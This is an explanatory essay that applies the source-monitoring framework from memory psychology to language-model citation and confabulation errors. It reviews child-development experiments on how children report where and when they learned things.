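# The source-monitoring framework and language model confabulation

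## What does the source-monitoring framework claim, and how could it apply to a language model?

Source monitoring is how people decide where, when, how or from whom remembered information came. People can make mistakes, such as recommending a restaurant to the friend who told them about it, or remembering taking a pill when they only thought about taking it. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out the best-known theory of these decisions, the source-monitoring framework. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make mistakes that look much the same. They may state a correct fact but credit it to the wrong paper or give it the wrong year.

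A well-documented example comes from 2025, when music publishers were suing Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, over its use of song lyrics in training. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, had filed an expert report that relied partly on an article by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke in *The American Statistician* about confidence intervals for rare events. A lawyer for Anthropic gave Claude the link to the article and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, volume, year and link, but it made up the title and named two other people as the authors. *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) shows Claude's citation beside the real reference. *Lawyer admits ‘embarrassing’ mistake after Anthropic’s Claude made up a source* (Dyos, 2025) reported that the lawyer's manual check missed the errors.

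Psychologists call it source amnesia when someone remembers a fact but forgets the circumstances in which they learned it. Whether the term fits what Claude did depends on what the theory behind it claims.

### How people work out a source

The source-monitoring framework grew out of a narrower theory of reality monitoring, which Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published in 1981. That theory was meant to explain how people tell memories of things they perceived from memories of things they generated themselves, and why they sometimes confuse the two. The wider framework absorbed it in the early 1990s, as Johnson and Mitchell describe in the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*.

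According to the source-monitoring framework, a memory typically carries no label for its source, so people infer the source from the qualities of what comes to mind, such as sights and sounds, place and time, emotion, and traces of their own thinking. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, a person whose memory of a news story has sound but no pictures may conclude that it came from the radio and not from television. Memories of imagined events tend to have less perceptual and spatial detail than memories of perceived ones, and more traces of deliberate mental work, such as the effort of forming an image. But the two kinds of memory overlap in these qualities. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, and a person can mistake a vivid enough dream for something that happened.

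Most of these judgements are quick and heuristic. For example, people infer that an event happened because their memory of it feels detailed. Sometimes they reason more slowly, by retrieving other facts and checking for conflict. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. People use this slower reasoning when a mistake would have consequences for them.

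When the memory itself gives too little to go on, people fall back on plausibility. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the case of someone who decides that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it sounds like one. Mathematical models of source monitoring keep this kind of guessing apart from real memory for the source. In the simplest version, suppose a person recognises an item, remembers its source with probability *d*, and otherwise guesses the right source with probability *g*. Then

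P(correct source) = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *g*

If a person remembers the source 20% of the time (*d* = 0.2) and guesses it correctly in 70% of the remaining cases (*g* = 0.7), they name the right source 76% of the time. Naming the right source is therefore poor evidence of remembering it when the right source is also the plausible one.

According to *The effect of disagreement on children’s source memory performance*, people seem not to tag most of their beliefs with a source when they acquire them, although they do weigh how reliable a source looks when deciding whether to believe it. The missing label is therefore less of a defect than it sounds. Reconstructing the source later is hard partly because the right answer can be unclear. For example, a person who expects rain after watching the forecast could have got that belief from the map, from the presenter's words, or by inference from both.

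Under the source-monitoring framework, the same processes produce both accurate and inaccurate source judgements. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, describe a brain-imaging result consistent with this. When people named the wrong source, activity patterns in the medial temporal lobe matched the content of that source. People make more errors when their attention wanders during learning, when the sources are similar, and when they judge in a hurry or by lax standards. Young children have more trouble than college students, especially with similar sources, and experiments on how children acquire the skill allow researchers to study its parts separately.

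The framework covers three kinds of judgement. External source monitoring is deciding between sources outside the person, such as whether Chris or Alex told a joke. Internal source monitoring is deciding between things the person thought or said, such as whether they said an idea aloud or only thought it. HED's *Source Memory* describes a laboratory version in which people rate some words for pleasantness and others for concreteness, and later have to remember which rating task went with which word. Reality monitoring is deciding whether a memory came from outside the person or from their own mind. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often misremember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it while listening and later mistook the thought for a word they had heard.

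### A rival account: fuzzy-trace theory

According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store two traces of an experience in parallel. The verbatim trace keeps the surface of the event, including the exact words and who spoke them, while the gist trace keeps the meaning. Verbatim traces fade faster, and memory of the source fades with them. The remaining gist is strong enough to make related things feel familiar.

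The two theories explain many experiments in nearly the same way. Ball, Robison and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Disqualifying Monitoring Underlie False Recognition*, studied how people reject misleading test items, such as "sleep" after a list containing "bed", or "nosedive" after "nosebleed". Both theories attribute wrongly accepting such an item to a failure to recollect at the time of the test, and Ball and colleagues use "monitoring" for the rejection process in either theory.

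The two accounts differ on what could fix a source error. If the person still has the evidence but judged it badly, then more care, more time or a stricter standard should help. If the verbatim trace is gone, deliberation can't recover it, though it may persuade the person to say "I don't know". Similarly, asking a language model to think harder about where a fact came from makes sense on the first account but is close to useless on the second.

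### What confabulation means, and to whom

In neurology, confabulation is a symptom that Moscovitch, in *Confabulation*, calls "honest lying": the patient says something false without knowing it is false or meaning to deceive anyone. His patient HW, aged 61, had widespread damage to both frontal lobes after surgery for a brain hemorrhage. HW said he had four children and gave roughly correct ages for two of them. He also said he had been married for about four months, though his record showed more than 30 years. When the interviewer asked how he had four children after four months of marriage, he laughed and said they were adopted.

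HW attached a wrong date to a true fact, and one popular theory holds that confabulation is fundamentally this kind of disorder of time and source. Moscovitch once wrote that it is source amnesia "magnified and extended to include a lifetime of experience". In the later chapter he keeps the observation but drops the causal claim, because muddled chronology cannot explain why some patients invent things outright, or why they confabulate about history and geography as well as their own lives. He instead attributes confabulation to a failure of strategic retrieval, the effortful search of memory and the checking of what the search turns up.

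Some experimental evidence supports the checking half. In *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010), patients and healthy people judged statements such as one saying that Moses brought the animals onto the Ark. Healthy people often accept that statement even though they know it was Noah. Only the confabulating patients were unusually likely to accept statements containing a completely unrelated name.

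Some writers on AI prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination", the usual term for false output from a language model. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, object that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model has no perceptions. "Confabulation" doesn't imply perception. Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, take the parallel with human confabulation seriously and propose giving people and models matching tasks.

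However, the term "confabulation" fits language models less closely than it seems to. Writers on AI usually describe confabulation as filling a gap in knowledge. Moscovitch says this is not true of primary confabulations, the initial false statements. HW was not filling a gap when he said "four months"; he was answering honestly. Only secondary confabulations, such as the adoption story, explain away a problem. These patients' most common error is also to give no answer at all, which language models are not known for.

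Machine-learning researchers have also given "confabulation" narrower meanings, and these conflict. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for a confident wrong answer that persists through every rewording, change of instruction and sampling setting they try. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, because the model evidently had the knowledge. The name comes from the Moses sentence, which the 2010 study used to investigate confabulation. Labels are fairly stable with about ten paraphrases. Trying more can only change a label from confabulation to illusion, so the measured rate of confabulation is an upper limit.

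Work on semantic entropy, a method of asking a model the same question several times and comparing the meanings of the answers, uses "confabulation" to mean nearly the opposite, wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, counts an answer as confabulation only if it departs from the vocabulary and framing of a proper answer, as an invented institution would. Calling Sydney the capital of Australia does not qualify. A wrong citation could be a confabulation under one of these definitions and not under another. The broad sense, a false statement made without intent to deceive and presented as if remembered or known, covers them all without assuming a cause. A model's tendency to guess has as much to do with how developers train and grade it as with anything resembling memory.

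### The parts of a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. During training, an algorithm goes through a huge collection of documents and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the words that actually came next become more probable. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions.

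After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The model can reproduce some passages from its training documents, but it has no copy of them to consult, and ordinary training keeps no record of which document changed which weight. Parametric memory is what a model can produce from its weights alone.

The context is the text available to the model while it answers: the user's messages, any documents or search results, and the model's own words so far. As the model processes this text, it computes activations, long lists of numbers that represent its internal state at each word. The software stores some of the results, known as keys and values, in a cache so they don't have to be recomputed as the model continues.

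Researchers can inspect a language model's internal states far more closely than a psychologist can inspect a memory. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations, such as whether a fact came from the context or from the weights. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers perform a causal intervention, in which they change an internal state and see whether the output changes.

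### A model's possible sources

A language model's answer can draw on the training data through the weights, on other people's text in the context, or on the model's own earlier output. One answer often mixes these sources. For example, a model may take a name from a document, add a date from its weights, and then treat the combination as settled because the sentence is now in the context. The framework leads to different expectations for each source.

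Training data should be the hardest source for a model to report. A person who reads a fact in a newspaper can also draw on a memory of reading it, such as where they sat and which morning it was. A model has only what was in the text, such as a byline, a house style, or the other claims that tend to appear nearby. In terms of the formula, *d* should be small and *g* should determine most of the answers. So a model should tend to name the kind of source that usually carries such a fact, such as a well-known author or a leading journal in a likely year. It should do well when the true source is typical and badly when it is unusual.

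Berberette and colleagues give an apparent example of this. They asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from 2023, to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then cite a source. It named and summarised a paper that does not exist. This result fits the prediction, but almost any theory on which the model lacks the information would also predict it. A sharper test would compare facts from typical and untypical sources and check whether the model's errors favour plausible sources. Another test comes from fuzzy-trace theory, which suggests that a model should be better at naming the source of a passage it can recite word for word than the source of a fact it can only paraphrase.

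Documents often name their own source, which complicates applying the framework to a language model. If a training document begins with its title and author, the model can learn the link between author and claim as it learns any other fact in the text. It could then name the author by recalling that link, without inferring the source from the qualities of a memory.

Sources are much easier to identify for text in the context, because the words are there in full and in order, and chat software marks who wrote what. A model should report these sources well, with most errors occurring where two documents resemble each other or where a document repeats something the model learned in training. But the source-monitoring framework is a theory of how people identify sources without labels, so it doesn't describe a model that simply reads a marker. It applies only where the markers are missing or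 the model fails to use them.

The framework is hardest to apply to a model's own output. People recognise their own ideas partly by traces of the thinking that produced them. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* describes the framework's view that memories originating in the self contain more information about cognitive operations and fewer perceptual details. In a standard model, the cached state for a word depends only on that word and everything before it, so it is the same whether the model generated the word or a user typed it in the same place. Generating a word therefore leaves no extra trace of effort. A model could still use the markers that label where text came from, or the fact that it tends to assign a high probability to its own words. Where neither helps, reality monitoring should be poor.

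Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six open models with the procedure used on people. The model either received a pair of words or supplied the second word itself, and then had to say which had happened. When the question came within the same trial, every model identified its own words perfectly, but this proves little because the word was still in the immediate context. When the questions came after a whole block of pairs, average accuracy was about 48% on the models' own words, slightly below chance, and 66% on words they had been given. Having the words somewhere in the conversation was therefore not enough for these models to identify their source reliably, though none of the six is among today's strongest models.

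### Source errors and factual errors

Psychologists score item memory and source memory separately. Item memory is memory for the thing itself, such as the fact that a certain dish was good. Source memory is memory for where, when or how a person learned it, such as the restaurant that served the dish. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* reports wide agreement that source memory is harder and that poor attention during learning harms it more. To make the same distinction in a language model, a researcher has to score source reports only on facts that the model got right. Otherwise, a model that knows little will look like one that forgets where it learned things.

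Real failures do not always fit neatly into one category. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) reports that in April 2026 he asked Claude to summarise a paper he had written with a colleague about using poetry workshops to talk to underserved groups about environmental change. The summary said the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, which is a factual error, since the study had not looked at memory. It also dated the paper to 2019 instead of 2018, which is a dating error about a paper that does exist. Losing track of a source can also cause a factual error. Berberette and colleagues imagine a model that has absorbed both medical literature and novels, and that would state a false fact in answer to a medical question because it mixes the two.

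A citation can also show either where the writer learned a claim or which document supports it. A scholar may learn something in a lecture and cite a textbook for it, and nobody calls that a memory error. The source-monitoring framework is about where someone learned a claim. Most people who ask a chatbot for a reference want a document that supports the claim, and a model could supply a good one that played no part in its training. Similarly, the year a paper came out is a fact about the world, separate from when someone learned of it. The time of learning belongs to that person's own history, and it is far from obvious that a model has a history of that kind.

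By these standards, Claude's citation for the Chen report is an odd example of source amnesia. The claim was Chen's, and a lawyer had already found the article. Claude had the link and only had to name the article's authors and title. It got a fact about the article wrong, and the mistake became a wrong source when the lawyers put the citation under Chen's claim.

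## How do children learn to report where and from whom they learned something?

Children start to report the sources of their knowledge accurately between about three and five years of age, but on many source-monitoring tasks they don't match adults until about ten. The parts of the skill appear at different ages, so an experimenter can sometimes find children who have one part without another. Studying these children helps researchers determine whether someone who names the wrong source has lost the information or has it and fails to use it, which they usually can't tell from an adult's mistake.

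### Knowing what is hidden but not how

In 1988 Alison Gopnik and Peter Graf had three- to five-year-olds learn about a hidden object by seeing it, hearing about it from an adult, or working it out from a clue, then asked them how they knew. Daniela O'Neill and Gopnik ran a similar experiment in 1991, in which children touched, saw or heard about an object in a tunnel. According to Matsui et al. (2006), the three-year-olds could identify the object but generally could not explain how they knew what it was.

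O'Neill and Chong (2001), in *Preschool Children's Difficulty Understanding the Types of Information*, extended the method to all five senses, with twenty 3-year-olds and twenty 4-year-olds. In one trial, the experimenter showed the child what to do without naming the action, and the child sniffed a bottle of bubble bath and said whether it was lemon or strawberry. The experimenter then immediately asked, "How did you find out the bubble bath is strawberry bubble bath?" Counting only spoken answers, the 3-year-olds were right 37% of the time and the 4-year-olds 57%, which was not a reliable difference. Many children answered with an action, such as drinking from the cup again. When O'Neill and Chong counted those answers too, the scores rose to 47% and 82%. Even then, six of the 3-year-olds failed all five trials, while none of the 4-year-olds did.

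About a third of the wrong answers were "because" or "I don't know". In others, the child repeated that the bubble bath was strawberry. Limited vocabulary does not fully explain these errors, because the 3-year-olds also did worse when they could answer by picking the correct body part for a Mr. Potato Head doll.

These children had smelled the bottle only seconds earlier, so ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Researchers have disagreed about the alternatives, and have read the 1991 experiment in two ways. O'Neill and Chong take its conclusion to be that young children fail to encode the source, and so have no memory of it to draw on. Haigh and Robinson (2007), in *What Children Know About the Source of their Knowledge*, quote a passage from the 1991 paper which suggests that the children remembered looking or touching but did not connect this with what they now believed. On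 this reading, the children did not infer that the experience had caused the belief.

### A missing memory or a missing inference?

Haigh and Robinson designed a game to separate the two. They used a tunnel with a curtained window in one side and an opening at each end for an arm, along with pairs of toys, such as two frogs that looked the same, one hard and one soft. A trial in which the child had to rely on the experimenter went as follows.

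1. The child handled both frogs and agreed that they looked alike but felt different. A glove puppet called Mole secretly put one of them in the tunnel.
2. The child looked through the window, which was no help in telling hard from soft, and guessed which frog it was.
3. The experimenter reached in, felt the frog and contradicted the child's guess.
4. The experimenter asked, "How do you know which one it is?" If necessary he offered a choice, such as "because you saw it, or because I told you about it?"
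5. He also asked who had looked inside and who had felt inside. Half of the children heard these questions before the "how do you know" question.

On other trials, the child had the useful experience and the experimenter did not. In both cases, the child had to work out which of two possible sources the knowledge came from. Most earlier experiments had only one source, so a child could answer "I saw it" without understanding that seeing had produced the knowledge.

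The first experiment tested 37 children aged three and a half to five and a half. When they had relied on the experimenter, they correctly explained how they knew on an average of 0.51 out of 2 trials, and correctly reported who had looked and who had felt on 1.00. When they had learned about the toy by seeing or feeling it themselves, the averages were 1.08 and 1.41 respectively. The children often remembered what had happened but couldn't say how they knew. They answered the question about how they knew better when the right answer was "I saw it" or "I felt it", so they had not simply misunderstood it.

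In a second experiment, 30 children reported which player had said the right thing and what the better-informed player had said. On average, they got both right on 3.07 trials out of 4, but on only 1.63 did they explain how they knew.

Haigh and Robinson conclude that the children lacked the causal inference, and that this favours the source-monitoring framework over fuzzy-trace theory. The framework treats remembering an event and judging it to be the source of a belief as separate steps, so a child can succeed at the first and fail at the second. In fuzzy-trace theory, the source is part of the verbatim trace, so a child who can retrieve "you felt it and said it was the soft one" should be able to name the source. A defender of fuzzy-trace theory could add a reasoning step after retrieval, but then the two theories would agree about these children.

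The evidence is weaker for the youngest children. In the first experiment, when the younger half (average age four years and one month) had relied on the experimenter, they correctly reported who had looked and who had felt on an average of 0.61 out of 2 trials, or about 30%. Guessing at both questions would give 25%. Some of these children may have been unable to remember what happened, as well as unable to infer how they knew. The older half provide better evidence, averaging 1.37 out of 2 for reporting what happened and 0.84 for reporting how they knew. The second experiment also has a weakness, because what the better-informed player had said always matched what the child now believed. A child could use that belief alone to answer what the player had said, but not who had been right.

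Researchers can test a language model in a similar way. They could give it two documents about the same thing, only one of which settles the question, and ask it to answer. They could then ask what each document said and, separately, which one the answer relied on. A model that can report what the documents said but not which one it relied on has the information but isn't using it to identify the source of its answer.

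### Doubting what someone said

Robinson, Haigh and Nurmsoo (2008), in *Children's working understanding of knowledge sources*, describe an everyday case in which people use source memory without being asked about a source. A companion on a country walk tells you she has spotted an unusual bird. That evening she mentions that she wasn't wearing her glasses at the time. If you remember that she was the one who told you about the bird, you become less sure it was there.

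The researchers had already found that children consider a speaker's access to the facts when deciding what to believe. In a preliminary study of 87 three- and four-year-olds, children repeated the experimenter's suggestion on an average of 1.61 out of 2 trials when he had felt the toy and they had only seen it, compared with 1.23 when neither he nor they had any useful information. The new experiments tested whether children still took his access into account after they had accepted what he said.

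In the first experiment, 38 three- and four-year-olds named a hidden toy, sometimes after feeling it themselves and sometimes after the experimenter told them what it was. He then said he wasn't sure he had felt or looked properly, and asked whether it could be the other toy. Of the 38 children, 37 said no when they had felt the toy themselves, but only 16 did when they had relied on him. The effect was clear only in the 4-year-olds. The thirteen 3-year-olds, who averaged three years and seven months, mostly stuck to what he had told them.

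Children could show this pattern simply by trusting what they are told less than what they feel. Robinson and colleagues therefore ran a version with 94 children in which the puppet Mole expressed the doubt for half of them. Mole had told the children nothing about the toy, so his doubt should matter less to a child who knows where the belief came from. The table shows how many children stuck to what the experimenter had told them, either immediately or after two minutes of colouring.

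| Age group and delay | After the puppet's doubt | After the experimenter's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 years, no delay | 58% | 24% |
| 3–4 years, two minutes | 43% | 42% |
| 4–5 years, no delay | 61% | 29% |
| 4–5 years, two minutes | 67% | 29% |

When asked immediately, both age groups took the experimenter's doubt more seriously. They made no such distinction when they had seen the toy themselves. The older group needed slightly less understanding to respond this way, because they had to remember who had told them but did not have to work out what a bad look at the toy implied. In pilot work, some 4- and 5-year-olds had reassured the experimenter that he was very unlikely to have made such a mistake, so with that age group he said only that he was unsure which toy it was and gave no reason.

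After two minutes the younger children no longer distinguished between the two doubters, even though the researchers continued only with children who still remembered which toy they had named. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that memory for a fact can outlast memory for its source. The source-monitoring framework also allows for this, because inferring a source requires some remembered detail. When Mole was the doubter, the younger children were still less sure of what they had heard than of what they had seen, so they seem to have kept a rough sense that the belief came second-hand.

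In a third experiment, with 59 children, Haigh and Robinson combined the doubt test with the question "How do you know?" Children who never said "because you told me" stuck to their answer on an average of 0.64 out of 2 trials after the experimenter's doubt and 1.25 after Mole's. Children who always explained correctly did so on 0.48 and 1.27. Those who never explained correctly still behaved as if they knew where their belief came from, even though they couldn't say so. With 59 children divided into six groups, the experiment might have been too small to detect a modest difference between those who could explain and those who couldn't.

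This test is also useful for language models because it does not rely on the model to report its sources. After a model has answered from a document, a user can tell it that the document is unreliable. A model that tracks its sources should then lower its confidence in the claims it took from that document, but not in its other claims.

### What changes when somebody disagrees

Children may sometimes have source information that they report only in the right circumstances. *The effect of disagreement on children’s source memory performance* describes three experiments with 100 children at the Budapest zoo. Each child either looked inside a box or heard from the experimenter what was in it. A cat puppet then asked the child what was inside, agreed or disagreed with the answer, and asked, "How do you know?"

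All the children could say what was in the box. The two groups of 4-year-olds named the right source on 64% and 61% of trials, and the 3-year-olds on 28%. Both groups of 4-year-olds were more accurate when Zirmi had disagreed (69% against 59% in the first group, and 66% against 56% in the second). The first difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the second came from a preregistered replication. Disagreement did not reliably change the 3-year-olds' accuracy.

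The children couldn't know beforehand whether Zirmi would disagree, so the difference must have arisen when they answered. A challenge may have made them doubt themselves and search for a justification, or it may have clarified what sort of answer the puppet wanted. In either case, at least some 4-year-olds who fail the question still have the information. The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show whether disagreement helped or agreement made the children careless.

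Zirmi also asked an easier question, "Did you see or were you told?" The 4-year-olds answered correctly about 80% of the time, whether or not he had disagreed. The 3-year-olds scored 53%. Guessing would give 50%, so their improvement from 28% is no evidence of memory, although *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* (2023) cites earlier findings that such choices help younger children. Baer et al. (2025) found a similar age difference among Turkish-speaking children, who scored 58% at three, not reliably above chance, and 66% at four. English-speaking children in the same research appeared to encode the correct source at every age tested.

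Studies disagree about which kind of source is easier for children to report. The Hungarian children did better when someone had told them what was in the box. The second group of 4-year-olds scored 72% when they had been told and 50% when they had looked. Haigh and Robinson found the opposite. They suggest that speech is a difficult source to understand because it can convey knowledge of any kind, whereas looking almost always reveals colour and feeling almost always reveals hardness. The results may also differ because in the tunnel game, a child who had relied on the experimenter had also looked inside, so "I saw it" was a tempting wrong answer, while the Hungarian children had only one source on each trial.

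### Learning from a person or a puppet

The hidden-object games test a belief that is seconds or minutes old. To study source memory over a longer period, researchers have children learn facts from two teachers. In *Microstructural Integrity of the Hippocampus During Childhood*, Callow, Canada and Riggins (2020) gave a version of this task to 93 children aged four to eight. The children watched videos in which a person taught six new facts and a puppet taught another six. One fact in a closely related study was that a group of rhinos is called a crash. The experimenters told the children to remember the facts but did not mention that the teacher would matter.

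About a week later, the children answered 22 questions. Twelve were about the taught facts, five about things most children know, and five about things most children don't. After each answer, the experimenter asked where or from whom the child had learned it. Children who didn't know the source could choose between a parent, a teacher, the person in the video, the puppet in the video, and having guessed or just known.

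A child can name the wrong source in three ways on this task. A child who says the person taught a fact that came from the puppet remembers the videos but confuses the two teachers. One who says "my teacher at school" no longer connects the fact with the videos at all. The third error is to say "I guessed" or "I just knew".

In 2002, Anna Drummey and Nora Newcombe compared the first two errors in children aged four, six and eight. They used the term "source amnesia" only for naming a source outside the experiment, and called a mix-up between the two teachers "source forgetting". Riggins (2014) reports that the 4-year-olds were more likely than either older group to show source amnesia, while the 6- and 8-year-olds made few such errors. Combining the two errors into one score would have hidden this age difference.

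"My teacher" is also a reasonable guess, because young children learn most of their facts from teachers and parents. A language model may be making a similar guess when it credits a claim to a well-known author.

Stoyell, Lundquist and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectories of hippocampal subregion development in the first years of life*, used a version in which, before teaching each fact, they asked whether the child already knew it and replaced it if so. Without this check, a child who says "my mum told me" might be right, having learned the fact before the study.

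Four-year-olds can sometimes remember for days how they learned something. *I Remember When You Taught Me That!* describes sixty 4- and 5-year-olds who took part in two interactive lessons staged by the researchers. Several days later, most of them could say how they had learned at least some of the facts. This is a lenient measure, but the result suggests that children did poorly with videos partly because the videos gave them little to remember.

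### Similar sources and imagined actions

Confusing two people in a video is an error of external source monitoring. Young children also have trouble with some forms of reality monitoring. In experiments from the 1980s, Mary Ann Foley, Marcia Johnson and their colleagues found that 6-year-olds were about as good as older people at telling what they had done from what someone else had done, but worse at telling what they had done from what they had only imagined doing.

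In *Developmental changes in memory source monitoring*, Lindsay, Johnson and Kwon (1991) explored the idea that children have particular trouble telling sources apart when the sources are similar. Doing something and imagining yourself doing it share the actor, the action and often the object, while your own action and another person's differ in ways that are easy to remember. This explanation is more general than the idea that children have a special problem with imagination, because it also covers confusion between two similar speakers, where neither memory comes from imagination.

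Video is another source that resembles real experience. According to *Binding an Event to Its Source at Encoding Improves Children’s source monitoring* (2016), Kim Roberts and Mark Blades found in 1999 that 4-year-olds were more likely than 6-year-olds and adults to think that events they had watched on video had really happened. The children had both seen and heard the events, so they could not use a vivid memory of sights and sounds to decide whether the events were real.

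If similarity is the main cause of such errors, the wrong sources a model names should tend to resemble the right one. For example, it should confuse two papers on the same topic by related authors more often than it confuses a paper with a novel. But a model with no information about the source might produce the same pattern, because the similar paper is also the more plausible guess. The experiments with children avoid this problem by giving both sources equally plausible content.

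### Executive function and the hippocampus

Adults with damage to the frontal lobes make many of the same source errors as young children, whose frontal lobes are still maturing. Researchers have therefore looked for a link between source monitoring and executive function, the abilities people use to direct their thinking towards a goal. Two of these abilities seem especially relevant: working memory, which might help a child hold two possible sources in mind and compare them, and inhibitory control, which might help the child suppress the wrong one.

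*The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* reports a test of this idea with 263 children aged four to eight, who took part in a live science demonstration and heard a story with similar content. Four to seven days later, an interviewer asked which details they recognised, then asked about the source of only those details. Half of the children considered one source at a time, and the others considered both together.

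Children with better working memory were more accurate in both kinds of interview. Inhibitory control was related to accuracy only when children considered the sources together, although the researchers had expected it to matter more when children considered the sources one at a time. Neither relationship remained significant once the analysis took age into account, so these data don't show that executive function contributes anything beyond age. Earlier studies had also given mixed results. Some asked children to recognise a detail and name its source in a single step, so a correlation with executive function could have come from either the recognition or the source judgement.

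Children aged four to six were more accurate when the interviewer's question had them consider both sources together, while seven- and eight-year-olds did equally well either way. Younger children may not think of comparing the sources unless the question requires it.

The hippocampus, a brain structure, is thought to bind the parts of an experience together, such as a fact and the person who stated it. Its internal connections keep developing until about age five to seven. Callow and colleagues used brain scans to measure how freely water moves through children's hippocampal tissue. Freer movement can mean that the tissue is less densely packed with nerve fibres and their connections. Children whose scans showed less water movement in the hippocampus remembered more facts together with their sources, and differences in the size of the hippocampus did not explain this.

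The score counted an answer only if the child got both the fact and the source right, so it could partly reflect memory for facts. However, memory for the facts alone was not significantly related to the scans, which supports the idea that the hippocampus matters for binding facts to their sources. The effect of age is harder to rule out, because older children both had less water movement and did better on the memory task.

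Stoyell and colleagues used scans taken much earlier, before the children were four. After adjustment for age and sex, the front part of the right hippocampus tended to be larger in children who did better on memory tests at early school age. Only 58 children returned for the later tests, and the correlation does not show that the larger volume caused the better memory.

### The order in which the skills appear

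By about four, most children can say whether they saw something or heard about it if those are the only two options. Explaining how they know is harder, especially when several things happened at once. Four-year-olds also often attribute a fact they learned a week earlier to someone who didn't teach it to them, but this is uncommon by six. Six-year-olds still confuse what they did with what they imagined doing more often than adults do. So a child who can report one kind of source may not be able to report another.

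Robinson and colleagues suggest that children may pass through three stages. At first they are overconfident in what people tell them. Later they doubt it at the right moments but cannot explain why, and finally they can also report the source. The evidence for this order is thin. In the first experiment, 15 children passed both the doubt test and a direct question about the source, and 13 failed both. Six passed only the doubt test, but four passed only the direct question. The researchers also tested each child only once, so they could not observe any child moving from one stage to the next.

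Children act on what they have seen and heard long before they can talk about where knowledge comes from. A language model might well acquire these abilities in the opposite order. It learns from text in which people constantly explain how they know things, so it could learn to produce such explanations without tracking its own sources. A fluent source report is therefore weaker evidence of source monitoring in a model than in a 4-year-old. The doubt test is the fairer comparison because it doesn't require an explanation.

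## How do children learn to report when they learned something?

Four- and five-year-olds often say they have long known a fact that an adult taught them only minutes earlier. *Children's Understanding of Knowledge Acquisition* (Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett, 1994) reports four experiments on this error. *Young Children's Reports of When Events Occurred* (Tang, Dickey and Samuelsen, 2016) gives an example. The children learned that tigers' stripes go up and down to camouflage them, and the experimenter then asked whether they had known this for a long time or had just learned it that day. Most said a long time. The children also thought other children would know the new animal facts, and they made the same mistake about facts from chemistry demonstrations.

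The results were more mixed when the experimenters taught new colour words. The 5-year-olds said they had not known the new words before the session and had always known familiar ones. The 4-year-olds did not make this distinction, but they did better when the experimenters made the teaching explicit. Some of the younger children may not have realised they were being taught.

In the fourth experiment, the children also received stickers, and 90% correctly said they had got the stickers that day. So they could tell "today" from "a long time" when the question was about an object.

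In 1997, Esbensen, Taylor and Stoess tested whether 4- and 5-year-olds recognise that they have just learned a fact or a movement. They taught the children that "grambees", which are invented animals, eat grass, and how to "zwib", which meant bending over and twisting to reach for the floor behind the heels. The children recognised more easily that a movement was new than that a fact was, but most still failed to recognise that they had just learned something. One of the two experiments is hard to interpret because the children answered at random even when asked about small gifts they had just received. They apparently did not understand the questions, and a child who doesn't understand a question about time can give the same answers as one who has forgotten.

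### Temporal distance and temporal location

William Friedman, a psychologist who studies memory for time, distinguishes two ways of knowing when something happened: by its temporal distance (how long ago it was) and by its temporal location (its place in a pattern such as the day, week or year). A person can strongly sense that something happened recently without knowing which day of the week it was.

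People can judge how long ago something happened from how vivid or faded the memory seems, but they usually have to work out when it happened, such as the time of day. In one of Friedman's studies, many adults recalling an earthquake from nine months earlier worked out the time of day from a routine event close to it, such as lunch. This resembles the source-monitoring framework's account of how people identify sources, because the memory has no time attached and the person infers one from its content.

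Children seem able to judge early on how long ago some events happened. Tang and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which preschoolers did as well as sixth-graders at saying whether their birthday or Christmas was longer ago. Locating an event within the week or year takes longer to learn. In Friedman's earlier experiments, 4-year-olds could give the time of day of an event from seven weeks before, but not the day of the week, the month or the season. Six- and eight-year-olds could place it on those longer scales too.

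Friedman and Lyon (2005), in *Development of Temporal-Reconstructive Abilities*, tested location over a longer period. They staged two demonstrations in the classrooms of 86 children aged 4 to 13, a few days before or after Halloween. In one, a hard-boiled egg was sucked into a bottle as the air inside cooled. The table shows how well the children dated the egg demonstration three months later, excluding those who gave no answer.

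| Average age | Average error in time of day | Said October or November | Said autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 years | 228 minutes | 17% | 67% |
| 6.9 years | 125 minutes | 53% | 67% |
| 8.9 years | 92 minutes | 53% | 68% |
| 11.1 years | 42 minutes | 62% | 75% |
| 13.3 years | 19 minutes | 69% | 85% |

Guessing would give 17% for the month and 25% for the season. The youngest children scored 67% on the season for one demonstration but only 36% for the other, which many of them had forgotten. Their estimates of the clock time were off by nearly four hours on average, so the early success with time of day in Friedman's other work did not carry over to this older event.

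The other demonstration included deliberate clues to its date. Each child taped an autumn leaf to a sheet of paper, and the presenter put a Halloween mask in a box. Few children remembered the clues, and only children in third grade or above mentioned the leaves when explaining how they knew the month or season.

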